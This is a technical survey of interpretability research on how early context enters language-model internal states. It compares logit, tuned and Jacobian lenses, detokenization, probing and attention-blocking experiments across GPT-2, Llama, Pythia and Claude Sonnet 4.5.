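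One example from Belrose and colleagues suggests that context can shape an early readout. In Pythia 12B, the tuned lens became very confident at early layers once the model had processed "It was the best of times", the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. They take this as a sign of memorisation. A table of word pairs would predict the words that follow just as it does in any other text, because it uses only the current word.

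### Accuracy by layer in GPT-2 Small

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) gives exact figures, which perplexity plots lack. They come from running GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and 12 blocks, on 204,800 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the percentage of positions at which the lens's top token was the true next token.

| Readout after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
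|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Block 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Block 3 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| Block 5 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| Block 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Block 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| Block 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Block 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Under the tuned lens, the first block adds 5.5 percentage points, and the next four add only 3.6 between them. Blocks 6 to 10 add 22.3, and the last two add 4.1. The logit lens shows the same acceleration in the second half of the model but a much smaller jump at the first block.

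This shape would fit a model that makes word-pair predictions in its first block and adds context mostly in its second half. Balogh's three examples fit it too. In the easy case, "Lincoln" was the top prediction after "Abraham" from the first block on. In the medium case, "moon" overtook "planet" only in the MLP of block 11. In the hard case, a prompt about the speed of light, "second" didn't become the top prediction until block 12.

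An accuracy curve doesn't show where a prediction came from. Either the direct path or attention could have produced "Lincoln" after "Abraham", and blocks 2 to 5 may have gathered context that only later blocks turned into predictions.

The curve also doesn't show reversals, where a correct guess gives way to a wrong one. The tuned lens ranked the right token first at the embedding or after at least one block for 47% of positions, while the model's final output was right for 39%, so about one position in twelve had a reversal. Some of these may be good word-pair guesses that later layers overrode. Others are probably luck, since 13 readouts give 13 chances to be right.

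### What predictors without context would score

These percentages need a baseline for comparison. The weakest useful one is a unigram predictor, which ignores even the current token and gives the overall token frequencies at every position. Its top guess is always the most common token, so its accuracy is that token's share of the text. "The" makes up roughly one in twenty words of English prose, so a unigram predictor would probably score around 5% on Wikipedia articles. The tuned lens does no better at the embedding, where its accuracy is 3.5%.

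A bigram table picks the likeliest next token for each current token, and so can't score lower than the unigram predictor on the text from which both take their counts:

$$\sum_a P(a)\max_b P(b\mid a)\;\ge\;\max_b P(b).$$

The three-sentence corpus about Sam has 17 tokens to predict, counting the end of each sentence as one. The unigram predictor gets 3 of them right and the bigram table gets 13. Bigram tables do far worse on real text, because most words have many possible successors. Balogh reports no bigram score for the Wikipedia text, so the 9.0% after block 1 and the 12.6% after block 5 could be above or below what word pairs alone would achieve. We therefore can't tell from the curve at which block the readout starts to benefit from context.

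The training objective of the tuned lens gives both baselines a special role. Suppose the state at some layer held no usable information. The lens would then have to make the same prediction everywhere, and the prediction with the lowest loss is the average of the model's final outputs over all positions. If the model's probabilities are accurate on average, this is close to the unigram prediction. Now suppose the state held only the identity of the current token, $a$. The best prediction would be

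$$q(b\mid a) = \mathbb{E}\big[p_{\text{final}}(b)\mid \text{current token } a\big],$$

the average final output over all the places where $a$ occurs. For an accurate model, this is close to the bigram prediction. The loss can therefore fall a long way before the lens uses any context. Part of the fall comes from knowing which tokens are common, and a further part from knowing which tokens follow which.

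*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives direct evidence that frequency can account for the tuned lens's early advantage over the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues trained a tuned lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that its matrix was nearly the identity in roughly the first third of the layers. When they removed the bias $b_\ell$, the readouts from these layers became almost the same as the logit lens's. The advantage therefore came almost entirely from the bias, which is the same for every input.

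At these layers, the tuned lens still adds the state to the bias, so its list can vary from token to token. Gurnee and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that it ignores the input. But a unigram predictor could produce this kind of improvement.

### Predictions that a lens creates or misses

A lens could also err in the opposite direction by overstating the current token's influence. Chang and Bergen tested this by removing every attention and MLP layer, leaving only the embedding, the normalization and the unembedding. They then measured how closely the surprisals of the resulting predictions correlated with those of a bigram table. Surprisal is the negative log-probability that a predictor assigns to the true next token, and the correlation is 1 if two predictors' surprisals rise and fall in exact proportion from token to token. Finally, they fitted a linear map between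 the embedding and the unembedding and measured the correlation again.

| Model | Embedding and unembedding alone | With a fitted linear map | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.305 | 0.615 | 0.690 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.628 | 0.936 | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 small (retrained) | 0.680 | 0.921 | 0.680 |

The first column confirms that the direct path in these models is not a good bigram table. The second shows that in two of the models, a single matrix can turn the embeddings into something close to a bigram table before any layer has run. Each embedding identifies its token, so the matrix can map it to likely next tokens. If a tuned lens learned such a matrix, it would give a false positive by showing a bigram prediction that the model had not made.

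The logit lens is prone to false negatives. If the first MLP stored a good bigram prediction along directions not yet aligned with $W_U$, the lens would show unrelated tokens. Chang and Bergen therefore consider the logit lens too weak a probe for early layers. They think the tuned lens may be too strong. They don't claim that models make intermediate bigram predictions, and they consider the term "intermediate prediction" not clearly defined.

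In Chang and Bergen's results, the full models' correlations with the bigram table are between 0.63 and 0.69 even though these models use context, so 0.68 is not impressive for the embeddings of GPT-2 small. Common tokens tend to get low surprisal from any reasonable predictor, so a unigram predictor would probably correlate with the table too, though Chang and Bergen don't report how strongly. Some of the correlation in the first column may therefore reflect token frequency rather than knowledge of word pairs.

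The second column shows what a linear map can do, but a tuned lens may not do as much. Chang and Bergen fitted their map to reproduce the final states of a subnetwork that they had trained to imitate bigram predictions. A tuned lens has to match the full model's output instead, and training may stop well before it finds the best map. Balogh's tuned lens scored 3.5% at the embedding, so it evidently had not learned a good bigram table there. The near-identity matrices in Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest the same thing. A tuned lens can therefore fall short of a bigram table in one study and create one itself in another, depending on how thoroughly it was trained.

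A simple precaution is to train the same kind of lens on the embeddings, before the first block, and count only what later layers add to that lens's score. For Balogh's lens, this would reduce the first block's contribution from 9.0 points to 5.5. Even those 5.5 points could come entirely from the current token, without attention, because an MLP can compute functions of that token that no linear map can.

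### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted a lens that shows what a state causes, where the tuned lens shows what it correlates with. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each entry of a final state changes when one entry of an earlier state changes slightly. The lens averages these slopes over prompts, over positions $t$, and over the present and all later positions $t'$:

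$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity gives the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, this lens has no bias to fit and no training target.

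#### Why averaging over positions matters

Averaging over $t'$ strongly affects what the lens can detect. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a state might encode three things, each with an effect on the present position and the next three positions.

| What the state encodes | Effect at the four positions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the text | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Likely next word | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
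| Something that alternates | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

The next word has the strongest immediate effect, but its average effect is half the topic's. Over 100 positions, its average would shrink to 0.02, while the topic's would stay at 1.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, analyse this effect for a version of the lens that averages over later positions only. For a direction $v$ of unit length in the state, they show that

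$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect, $\rho_\tau$ measures how steady the effect is across positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across texts. Both $\rho$ values lie between 0 and 1. A direction therefore needs a large, steady and consistent effect to be prominent in the lens. The paper gives a document's topic as an example of something steady and the type of the current word as an example of something that changes quickly. In four open models, the lens's directions consistently had higher values of both $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ than random directions.

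A bigram prediction concerns one token and usually becomes irrelevant as soon as that token appears. Its effect may be consistent across texts but varies from position to position, so the Jacobian lens would tend to miss early bigram predictions even if the model made them. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants of the lens that pick out effects fluctuating at a chosen rate. These might suit bigram predictions better, though Ostrow and colleagues demonstrated them only on a toy task.

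Gurnee and colleagues tried a version restricted to the current position and report that their qualitative results still held. They judged it by whether it revealed intermediate steps of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't establish how well it would detect bigram predictions.

#### Three ranges of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100, as percentages of its depth. Up to about layer 38, the lists were noisy and mostly uninterpretable. They almost never contained the token the model went on to predict, and their scores looked close to random. From about layer 38 to layer 92, the lists contained recognisable concepts, which often stayed at the top from one position to the next. Agreement with the model's next-token prediction rose slowly in this range and then steeply in the last few layers.

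In one example, researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the top word over a range of middle layers was "orange". The readout switched to "edly", the next token, only in the final layers. In a larger set of such trials, the target concept almost never appeared without the instruction. The "orange" readout clearly depends on context, since no table of word pairs would put "orange" after "ook", and it is clearly not a next-token prediction.

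The switch at the end may happen because the few remaining layers carry little information to other positions, and most of a state passes unchanged into the final state at its own position. $J_\ell$ therefore approaches the identity in these layers, and the Jacobian lens becomes nearly the same as the logit lens.

#### Two explanations for the early noise

Gurnee and colleagues leave open why readouts from the first third of the layers are so noisy. Either the lens misses content that is present, or the early states contain nothing that the model could put into words and that a linear method could also read.

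Some of their measurements suggest that the lens has poor resolution at these depths. Its vectors for different tokens lie in a small subspace of the state, so it can't detect most differences between two early states. The average slope may also summarize so many remaining layers poorly, because effects that vary from text to text cancel out. Some apparent noise may be content without a single-token name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of "photo", which could be part of "photoperiodism" or many other words.

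Another experiment suggests that something in the model itself changes around layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and followed them with an artificial blend of two countries' embeddings. They varied the proportions of the blend and, without using a lens, compared the state at each layer with the states for the two unblended countries. In early layers, the state moved roughly in proportion to the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country's state, then switched abruptly to the other's when the blend crossed a threshold.

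This is good evidence for a real transition in how the model represents the current token. But an early layer could still predict the next token from a blend, without resolving it to either country. The lens also picked up some information before the transition. When the embedding wasn't blended, the country's name began to appear in the lists after only a few layers, so at least some early content just repeats the input.

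#### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses by how closely their readouts matched the model's actual next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training objective. The Jacobian lens was worst, trailing even the logit lens through most of the network. In the first third of the network, any two lenses agreed on the top token at most occasionally.

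The lenses ranked differently when tested on intermediate steps of reasoning. In one prompt, the model had to identify Mars to answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 on. Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens ranked that step higher than the other lenses did on every set, and the tuned lens did worst.

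Erasing a lens's direction for the intermediate word from the state tests whether the model uses that direction. On prompts that need several steps of reasoning, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as erasing either of the other two lenses' directions.

The early "red" is a different kind of false positive from the bigram predictions that worried Chang and Bergen, because it depends on context. The state at layer 38 presumably contains information from which a trained map can predict the answer before the model has computed it. If the tuned lens can extract "red" from the state with a linear map, the information is there, but the model may not yet have used it to form a prediction.

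*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, explains the difference in similar terms. A fitted map estimates what the final state will probably contain, including everything that later layers usually compute from the present state. A slope describes the effect of a change too small to set off that computation. The review also notes that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to one position did only slightly better than the logit lens in these tests. Most of the Jacobian lens's advantage therefore came from later positions, which are irrelevant to the immediate next token.

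#### Results on other models

The same review reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with a lens computed from 25 prompts. The lens again recovered intermediate steps in multilingual prompts and prompts with typos. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimenter error or because the model is less capable. The layers also divided into four or five partly overlapping ranges instead of three clear ones. The boundary at layer 38 may therefore be specific to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the first third of another model need not behave the same way.

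In an informal replication on GPT-2 small and medium, the logit lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found for next-token prediction in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it isn't a refutation. But the logit lens also did better at anticipating the tokens one to five positions further on, which is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the Jacobian lens. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the replication computed the Jacobian lens from at most 150 passages of text.

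The GPT-2 test also gives an idea of how much token frequency can make an early readout look more accurate. GPT-2's final normalization ends by adding a fixed vector, which contributes the same logits to every readout of either lens. In the small model, these fixed logits correlate at 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. At the earliest layer, the logit lens gave the model's eventual top token a median rank of 43 with the fixed logits and 910 without them.

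## How soon context enters a token's internal state

Every lens turns a state into a prediction, and this step is unreliable in early layers. Researchers can avoid it by examining the state directly, for example by testing whether a simple classifier can recover earlier tokens from it. Such methods show that context enters the state within the first few layers. Much of the earliest context comes from neighbouring tokens and helps identify the current word.

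### Joining the pieces of words

Tokenizers split many words and names into pieces that mean little on their own. GPT-2 receives "Libertarian" as "Liber" and "tarian", so at "tarian" the model can't identify the word until attention has brought in information about "Liber". Researchers call the joining of such pieces detokenization.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for the start of this process in the weights of the 12-layer GPT-2. In the first layer, a head's input at each position is a token vector $e$ plus a position vector $p$. The score that decides how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ is therefore

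$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i+p_i)^T\, W\, (e_j+p_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b^T (e_j+p_j)}{\sigma_j}.$$

Here $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, $b$ comes from the query bias, and $\sigma$ is the spread by which normalization divides each vector. The formula is exact because the rest of the normalization folds into $W$ and $b$, and terms that are the same for every $j$ cancel in the softmax. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms, all computable from the weights for any pair of tokens and positions.

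| Term | What it does in GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Current token with earlier token | In some heads, favours pairs that form a word or name |
| Current position with earlier position | Varies in waves, but favours nearby positions |
| Earlier position alone | Rises steadily towards the current position |
| Earlier token alone | In several heads, favours rare tokens |
| Two mixed terms (token with position) | Little |

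The first term corresponds to the query-key table in the one-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, but includes normalization. When the current token is "iens", head 7 gives its two highest scores in the vocabulary to " sap" and "Al", which combine with it to form "sapiens" and "Aliens". When the current token is " Obama", the second and third highest scores go to " President" and " Michelle".

Kamoda and colleagues also measured how well this term separates tokens that often precede the current one in web text from the rest of the vocabulary. Head 7 scored 0.88 and head 11 scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Head 1 scored only 0.40, because it mostly favours earlier copies of the current token. On real text, head 7 attended mainly to the nearest tokens, as the position terms predict.

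The first layer of GPT-2 attends to the other pieces of a word, so context can enter a token's internal state in that layer. But the six terms describe only where attention goes, and the information a head moves depends on other matrices. The terms also don't explain how the model avoids joining neighbouring tokens that are already complete words. The clean separation of token and position relies on GPT-2's learned position vectors, which Llama and most other recent models lack.

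### From a neighbouring piece to a whole word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied what attention contributes by artificially splitting words that have their own token, so that they knew what state the model should reach. When "poor" is split into "po" + "or", Llama-2-7B's state at "or" near the top of the network has a cosine similarity of 0.91 to its state for the single token "poor". When "error" is split into "err" + "or", the similarity to "error" is only 0.48. The current token is "or" in both cases, so the difference must come from the context.

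For thousands of such pairs, Busigin and Pinter copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed one and checked whether the late state moved towards the successful word. Copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. Copying first-layer outputs had no effect, which shows only that first-layer attention brought in nothing that helped to rebuild the word. Busigin and Pinter go too far when they conclude that the second position contains only its own token until the second layer's attention, since first-layer attention could have brought in other information.

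In pairs that share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the second layer's MLP output closed 53%. Attention apparently delivers information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current token. The algebra can't divide this kind of interaction into a token part and a context part.

The vectors from the three most important heads barely resemble the whole word's embedding. Their average cosine similarity to it was 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Searching for the word itself at this point would find almost nothing, although the rest of the network can rebuild the word from the information present.

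The speed of this process varies between models. Among twelve models, those with rotary position encoding, which makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, closed 80% of the gap within one to five layers, while those with learned position vectors, like GPT-2, needed five to ten. In models of GPT-2's type, attending to the right piece in the first layer may therefore only start the process.

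When a model fails to join the tokens of a split word, its prediction can still resemble a bigram prediction, made without context, at the last layer. After "advance" + "d", Llama-2-7B predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were starting "draft" or "diet". After "ad" + "vanced", its predictions nearly matched those for the intact word.

#### Words from single letters

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed models whole questions split into single letters. They compared each internal state with the input embeddings and counted an original token as recovered if it ranked among the top five matches at any position. In Gemma-2-9B, up to 97% of the tokens were recoverable, most of them in early layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter were recoverable in early layers and most of the rest only in the middle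 and late layers. Blocking attention between letters of the same word in the first five layers reduced recovery.

Llama seems to rely more on the early quarter than on the later recoveries. Accuracy on the questions fell sharply when Yang and colleagues removed the original tokens' directions from early layers onwards, but changed little when they started in later layers.

Llama-3.2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, so comparing its states with the input embeddings amounts to applying a logit lens without the final normalization. A logit-lens list from an early layer of such a model may therefore contain a word that attention has helped to assemble from several pieces. That word depends on context, but it is the latest word in the input, not a prediction of the next one.

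### Stages of inference

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, placed detokenization in a broader account of how processing changes with depth. They deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, or ran two adjacent layers in reverse order. The models generally kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. Changes to middle layers did little harm, and swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. But deleting or displacing the first layer was catastrophic in every model and left predictions spread over many tokens. Belrose and colleagues also found that the first layer was the only one whose deletion did serious damage.

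Lad and colleagues draw on these and other results to propose four overlapping stages. Early layers join nearby tokens into words and names, and the next layers build features of meaning. Around the middle of the network, the model starts turning these features into candidate next tokens. The last layers suppress some candidates and adjust the model's confidence.

They explain the first layer's importance by treating it as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token. The deletion experiment can't establish this, because it removes the layer's attention and MLP together. The collapse shows that later layers need the first layer's output, but not which part. The first MLP does depend only on the current token in Pythia, but not in GPT-2, where the MLP runs after attention.

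Lad and colleagues' evidence for the second stage is more relevant to early readouts. They trained linear classifiers to decide whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. The word is identical in both, so a classifier needs information from context to do better than guessing. Accuracy rose through the early layers and peaked near the middle of the network. Over the same layers, the logit lens probabilities were still spread over many tokens. They infer that the model has features of meaning by then but doesn't yet use them for prediction.

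This is plausible, but the evidence on both sides of the comparison is weak. The classifiers' accuracy peaked at only around 60%, when guessing would give 50%. The widely spread probabilities may only reflect the logit lens's poor fit to these layers.

### Token erasure

If attention brings earlier tokens into the current state, a classifier should be able to identify them from that state. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear classifiers on the states of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each classifier used the states from a single layer to predict the current token, one of the three before it, or the next one.

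In ordinary text, classifiers gradually became less accurate with depth at identifying the current and previous tokens, and more accurate at identifying the next token. Accuracy on the current and previous tokens fell much more abruptly at the last token of a name or multi-token word. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, a classifier tends to lose the ability to identify either "Star" or "Wars" within the early layers. Earlier tokens of the same names showed no such drop. When the name was a single token, the classifiers could identify the token before it nearly 100% of the time.

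Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole unit. If so, the state at "Wars" contains context early, and the separate tokens become hard to read because the model has used them. "Erasure" may be too strong a word, because a linear classifier trained on all kinds of text could also fail if the information had moved to other directions or taken a nonlinear form.

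Erasure is also an unreliable way to detect words. A search of 500 Wikipedia articles found about 1,800 sequences with strong erasure in Llama-2-7B. Around 45% of these were multi-token words or names, but they made up less than 2% of the multi-token words and names in the articles. In Llama-3-8B, whose vocabulary is four times as large, only 5% of the sequences were words or names. Many of the others were longer phrases, such as "gold medalists".

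### The same word in different contexts

An older approach ignores which information has arrived and asks how much a word's state changes from one text to another. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, defined the self-similarity of a word as the average cosine similarity between its states in $n$ different contexts:

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}_\ell(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{j}\sum_{k \ne j} \cos\!\big(h_\ell^{(j)}, h_\ell^{(k)}\big),$$

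where $h_\ell^{(j)}$ is the state after layer $\ell$ at the word's $j$-th occurrence. If a model used only the current token, this would equal 1 at every layer, apart from the effect of position.

Raw self-similarity is misleading, because even unrelated words have similar states. In the 12-layer GPT-2, two random words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, and of almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-word average from each score. For example, a raw self-similarity of 0.7 in layer 5 would become about 0.1. The adjusted scores fell with depth and were close to zero in GPT-2's last layer. Function words such as "the" and "of" have few distinct senses, but their states varied most, probably because they appear in so many different contexts.

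A better-known result from the same paper is that a single fixed vector explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's states. This figure also has a baseline subtracted from it, so it doesn't mean that over 95% of a state comes from context. For example, if one direction explained 64% of the variance for a given word and 60% for a random mixture of words, the adjusted figure would be 4%.

*How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (2024) calculated self-similarity for Llama 3 and 3.1 models with the same kind of baseline, but to study distant context. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) is more useful for judging the depth at which context enters. It estimated how varied the states at each layer of Llama-3.2-1B are after 1, 2, 4 and up to 1,024 tokens of text. The variety grew with the length of the text and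 then levelled off, at longer lengths in deeper layers, which suggests that deeper layers take in more of the preceding text. The estimate relies on a second network that compresses the states, so it doesn't show exactly how much context they contain.

### Context-mixing ratios

A further measure estimates how much of a state comes from other positions. Attention weights alone make this share look enormous, because most of a head's weight usually falls on other tokens. But the residual connection also carries the old state forward unchanged, and that state may be much larger than what attention adds. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split the result of an attention step into a part from other positions, $c_i$, and a part from the position itself, $s_i$. The context-mixing ratio compares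 their lengths:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i\rVert}{\lVert c_i\rVert + \lVert s_i\rVert}.$$

The average ratio per layer depends heavily on what the calculation includes.

| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Also the size of the vectors that attention moves | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Also the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
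| Also normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The ratio was higher in earlier layers than in later ones, so the first layers do a relatively large part of the mixing. Even a low ratio compounds across layers. If every layer replaced 18.8% of the state with material from other positions, only about 54% of the original would remain after three layers and 8% after twelve. This estimate is crude and ignores the MLPs, but it shows why 18.8% isn't the share of context in the finished state. From the second layer on, the part counted as a position's own already includes context from earlier layers.

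BERT and RoBERTa are masked language models, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so the numbers may not carry over to models that predict the next token. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extended the method to GPT-2 and to the MLPs. It found that MLPs amplify certain combinations of tokens, including pairs of pieces that form one word, but neighbouring components often cancel much of this effect. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) derived the corresponding decomposition for Llama and Qwen, so the same measurement can be made on those models.

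*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) makes a simpler comparison for GPT-2 Medium. It subtracts the token embedding from the state and calls the remainder context. The embedding has a length of about 3.1, and the remainder grows from 6.3 near the bottom of the network to 9.7 in the last layer. Such figures can easily overstate context, because the remainder also contains everything that the MLPs have computed from the current token alone.

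The two parts point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35. The paper interprets this as context overwriting the token's identity, but an MLP could also produce this effect without using context, by cancelling the tendency of GPT-2's tied embeddings to repeat the current token.

### When the readout stays the same

The measurements of states are compatible with the bigram-like early readouts. In an invented example, a state has only two entries, $x$ and $y$. The logit for "Obama" is $2x + 0.1y$, and the logit for a comma is $-0.1y$. The current token, "Barack", contributes $(2, 0)$, and attention then adds $(0, 3)$ from the context. A later MLP subtracts $y$ from $x$.

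| State | $x$, $y$ | "Obama" | comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token only | 2, 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| After attention | 2, 3 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| After the later MLP | −1, 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

After the attention step, the context accounts for 60% of the state by the mixing-ratio formula. A classifier could easily read the context from $y$, and self-similarity would be well below 1. The logit lens would still show a confident bigram prediction, because $W_U$ hardly responds to $y$. The context changes the prediction only when the MLP moves it into $x$.

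In a real model, that later step might never happen, so context may not affect the next-token prediction even when scores on these measures are high. It may also affect the prediction when scores are low, since a very small addition can decide between two tokens with nearly equal logits.

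## Experiments that remove or replace the context

Context can be present in a state without changing the readout, so measuring states can't establish how much the readout depends on earlier tokens. A more direct test is to remove or alter those tokens' influence and see whether the readout changes.

### Blocking attention

The most literal way to isolate the token-only route is to let the current position attend only to itself. Setting a link's attention score to −∞ before the softmax gives it a weight of exactly zero. A researcher does this in every layer for every link from the current position to an earlier one, reruns the model, and applies the lens after each layer. For a candidate next token $b$ at layer $\ell$, the effect of context on its logit is

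$$\Delta_\ell(b) = z_\ell^{\text{normal}}(b) - z_\ell^{\text{blocked}}(b).$$

The blocking has to begin in the first layer. If it began at layer 10, the state would already contain whatever attention had added in earlier layers.

The method assumes that the model processes the current token in isolation as it does in normal text, which is doubtful. Suppose an attention head normally gives the current token a weight of 0.05 and puts most of the rest on the first token of the text. Many heads use the first token this way, as an "attention sink", when they have little information to move. If all other links are blocked, the weight on the current token rises to 1, so the head adds twenty times as much of that token's information as usual. Later layers then receive a state unlike any in training. One remedy is to leave the first token visible. Another is to delete the blocked contributions without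 rescaling the remaining weight, but the weight of 0.05 still depends partly on the context.

Published experiments have carried out parts of this procedure. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) studied questions that follow an irrelevant passage and blocked the last position from attending to the passage at two layers (18 and 24 in Mistral). The last position could still attend to the question, so this was far from a token-only run. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) restricted every layer of a trained transformer to the nearest 64 positions. The loss rose by 0.36 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.43. This shows that distant context matters for the final output, but not at what depth it matters.

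Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, ran common tokens with only the beginning-of-text marker before them. At each layer, they compared the resulting state with the token's average state over all its occurrences in ordinary web text. As a second substitute for context, they replaced each head's attention with fixed values for the average attention from one token to another. The results table gives the cosine similarity to the true average state, after subtracting what all tokens have in common and averaging over layers.

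| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token alone | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The isolated token was the worse match at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. In Qwen-3-14B, its state was on average 1.18 times as far from the target as the mean of all tokens was, so using that mean regardless of the token's identity would have given a closer match.

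Both rows of the table depend only on the current token, but the first is for the token with no context and the second is for the token with average context. Subtracting the first from a normal run leaves everything the earlier text contributes, including the effect of having any earlier text at all, while subtracting the second leaves only what is specific to this text. A claim about how much context contributes to a readout is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher says which row they subtracted.

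Adler and colleagues also replaced attention in Pythia models at different stages of training, this time using average weights for the tokens present in the text and ignoring their order. For about the first 100 training steps, the replacement changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat, although the loss had fallen by more than three nats. From around step 128, the replacement raised the loss by increasing amounts. If the models used context at all during those first 100 or so steps, they used it as an unordered collection of tokens.

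### Swapping the context

Context swapping avoids the unusual internal states that blocking creates. The researcher keeps the current token and its position, puts different text before it, and measures how the readout changes at each layer. This assumes that the chosen texts are a fair sample of what can precede the token. The method typically fails by missing the effects of whatever the texts have in common. If every text is English prose, for example, the effect of an English prose context looks like a property of the token.

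Tuomi varied the context in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, using two sentences that ended in "dull", one about an afternoon spent reading a novel and the other about an afternoon spent watching a lecture. Tuomi subtracted one state at "dull" from the other and multiplied the difference by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. At layer 4 of 32, this already gave "novels" and "literary" in one direction and "participants" and "seminar" in the other. The state therefore contained information about the context that $W_U$ could partly decode, at a depth where ordinary logit-lens lists for such sentences mostly contain function words.

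When one sentence ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", the difference between the states at layer 1 was about ten times as large as when both ended in the same word. Word endings such as "ly" and "ers" then dominated the readout, and the novel and the lecture appeared only at layers 30 to 32. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the early state far more than replacing the situation the sentence described, which illustrates why the current token must match. However, Tuomi chose the published examples from several hundred readings.

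#### Splitting the variance

With several tokens and several contexts, the movement of the readout can be split into two shares. Let $z$ be the logit of one candidate next token and $a$ the current token. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[z \mid a]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(z \mid a)\big].$$

The first term measures how much the average logit differs between current tokens. The second measures how much the logit varies between contexts when the token stays the same. The invented logits below are for one candidate after two current tokens, A and B, each in the same two contexts.

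| Layer and current token | Context 1 | Context 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, A | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Early, B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Late, A | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Late, B | 7 | −1 | 3 |

The overall mean is 4 at both layers. At the early layer, the two token means each differ from it by 2, so the variance between tokens is 4. Each logit differs from its own token's mean by 1, so the variance within tokens is 1. The current token therefore explains 4/5 of the total variance, or 80%. At the late layer, the variance is 1 between tokens and 16 within them, so the current token explains 1/17, or about 6%.

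Most of this fall occurs because the context's effect grows. The token's share would have dropped to 20% even if its variance had stayed at 4, so a falling share does not prove that information about the token has faded.

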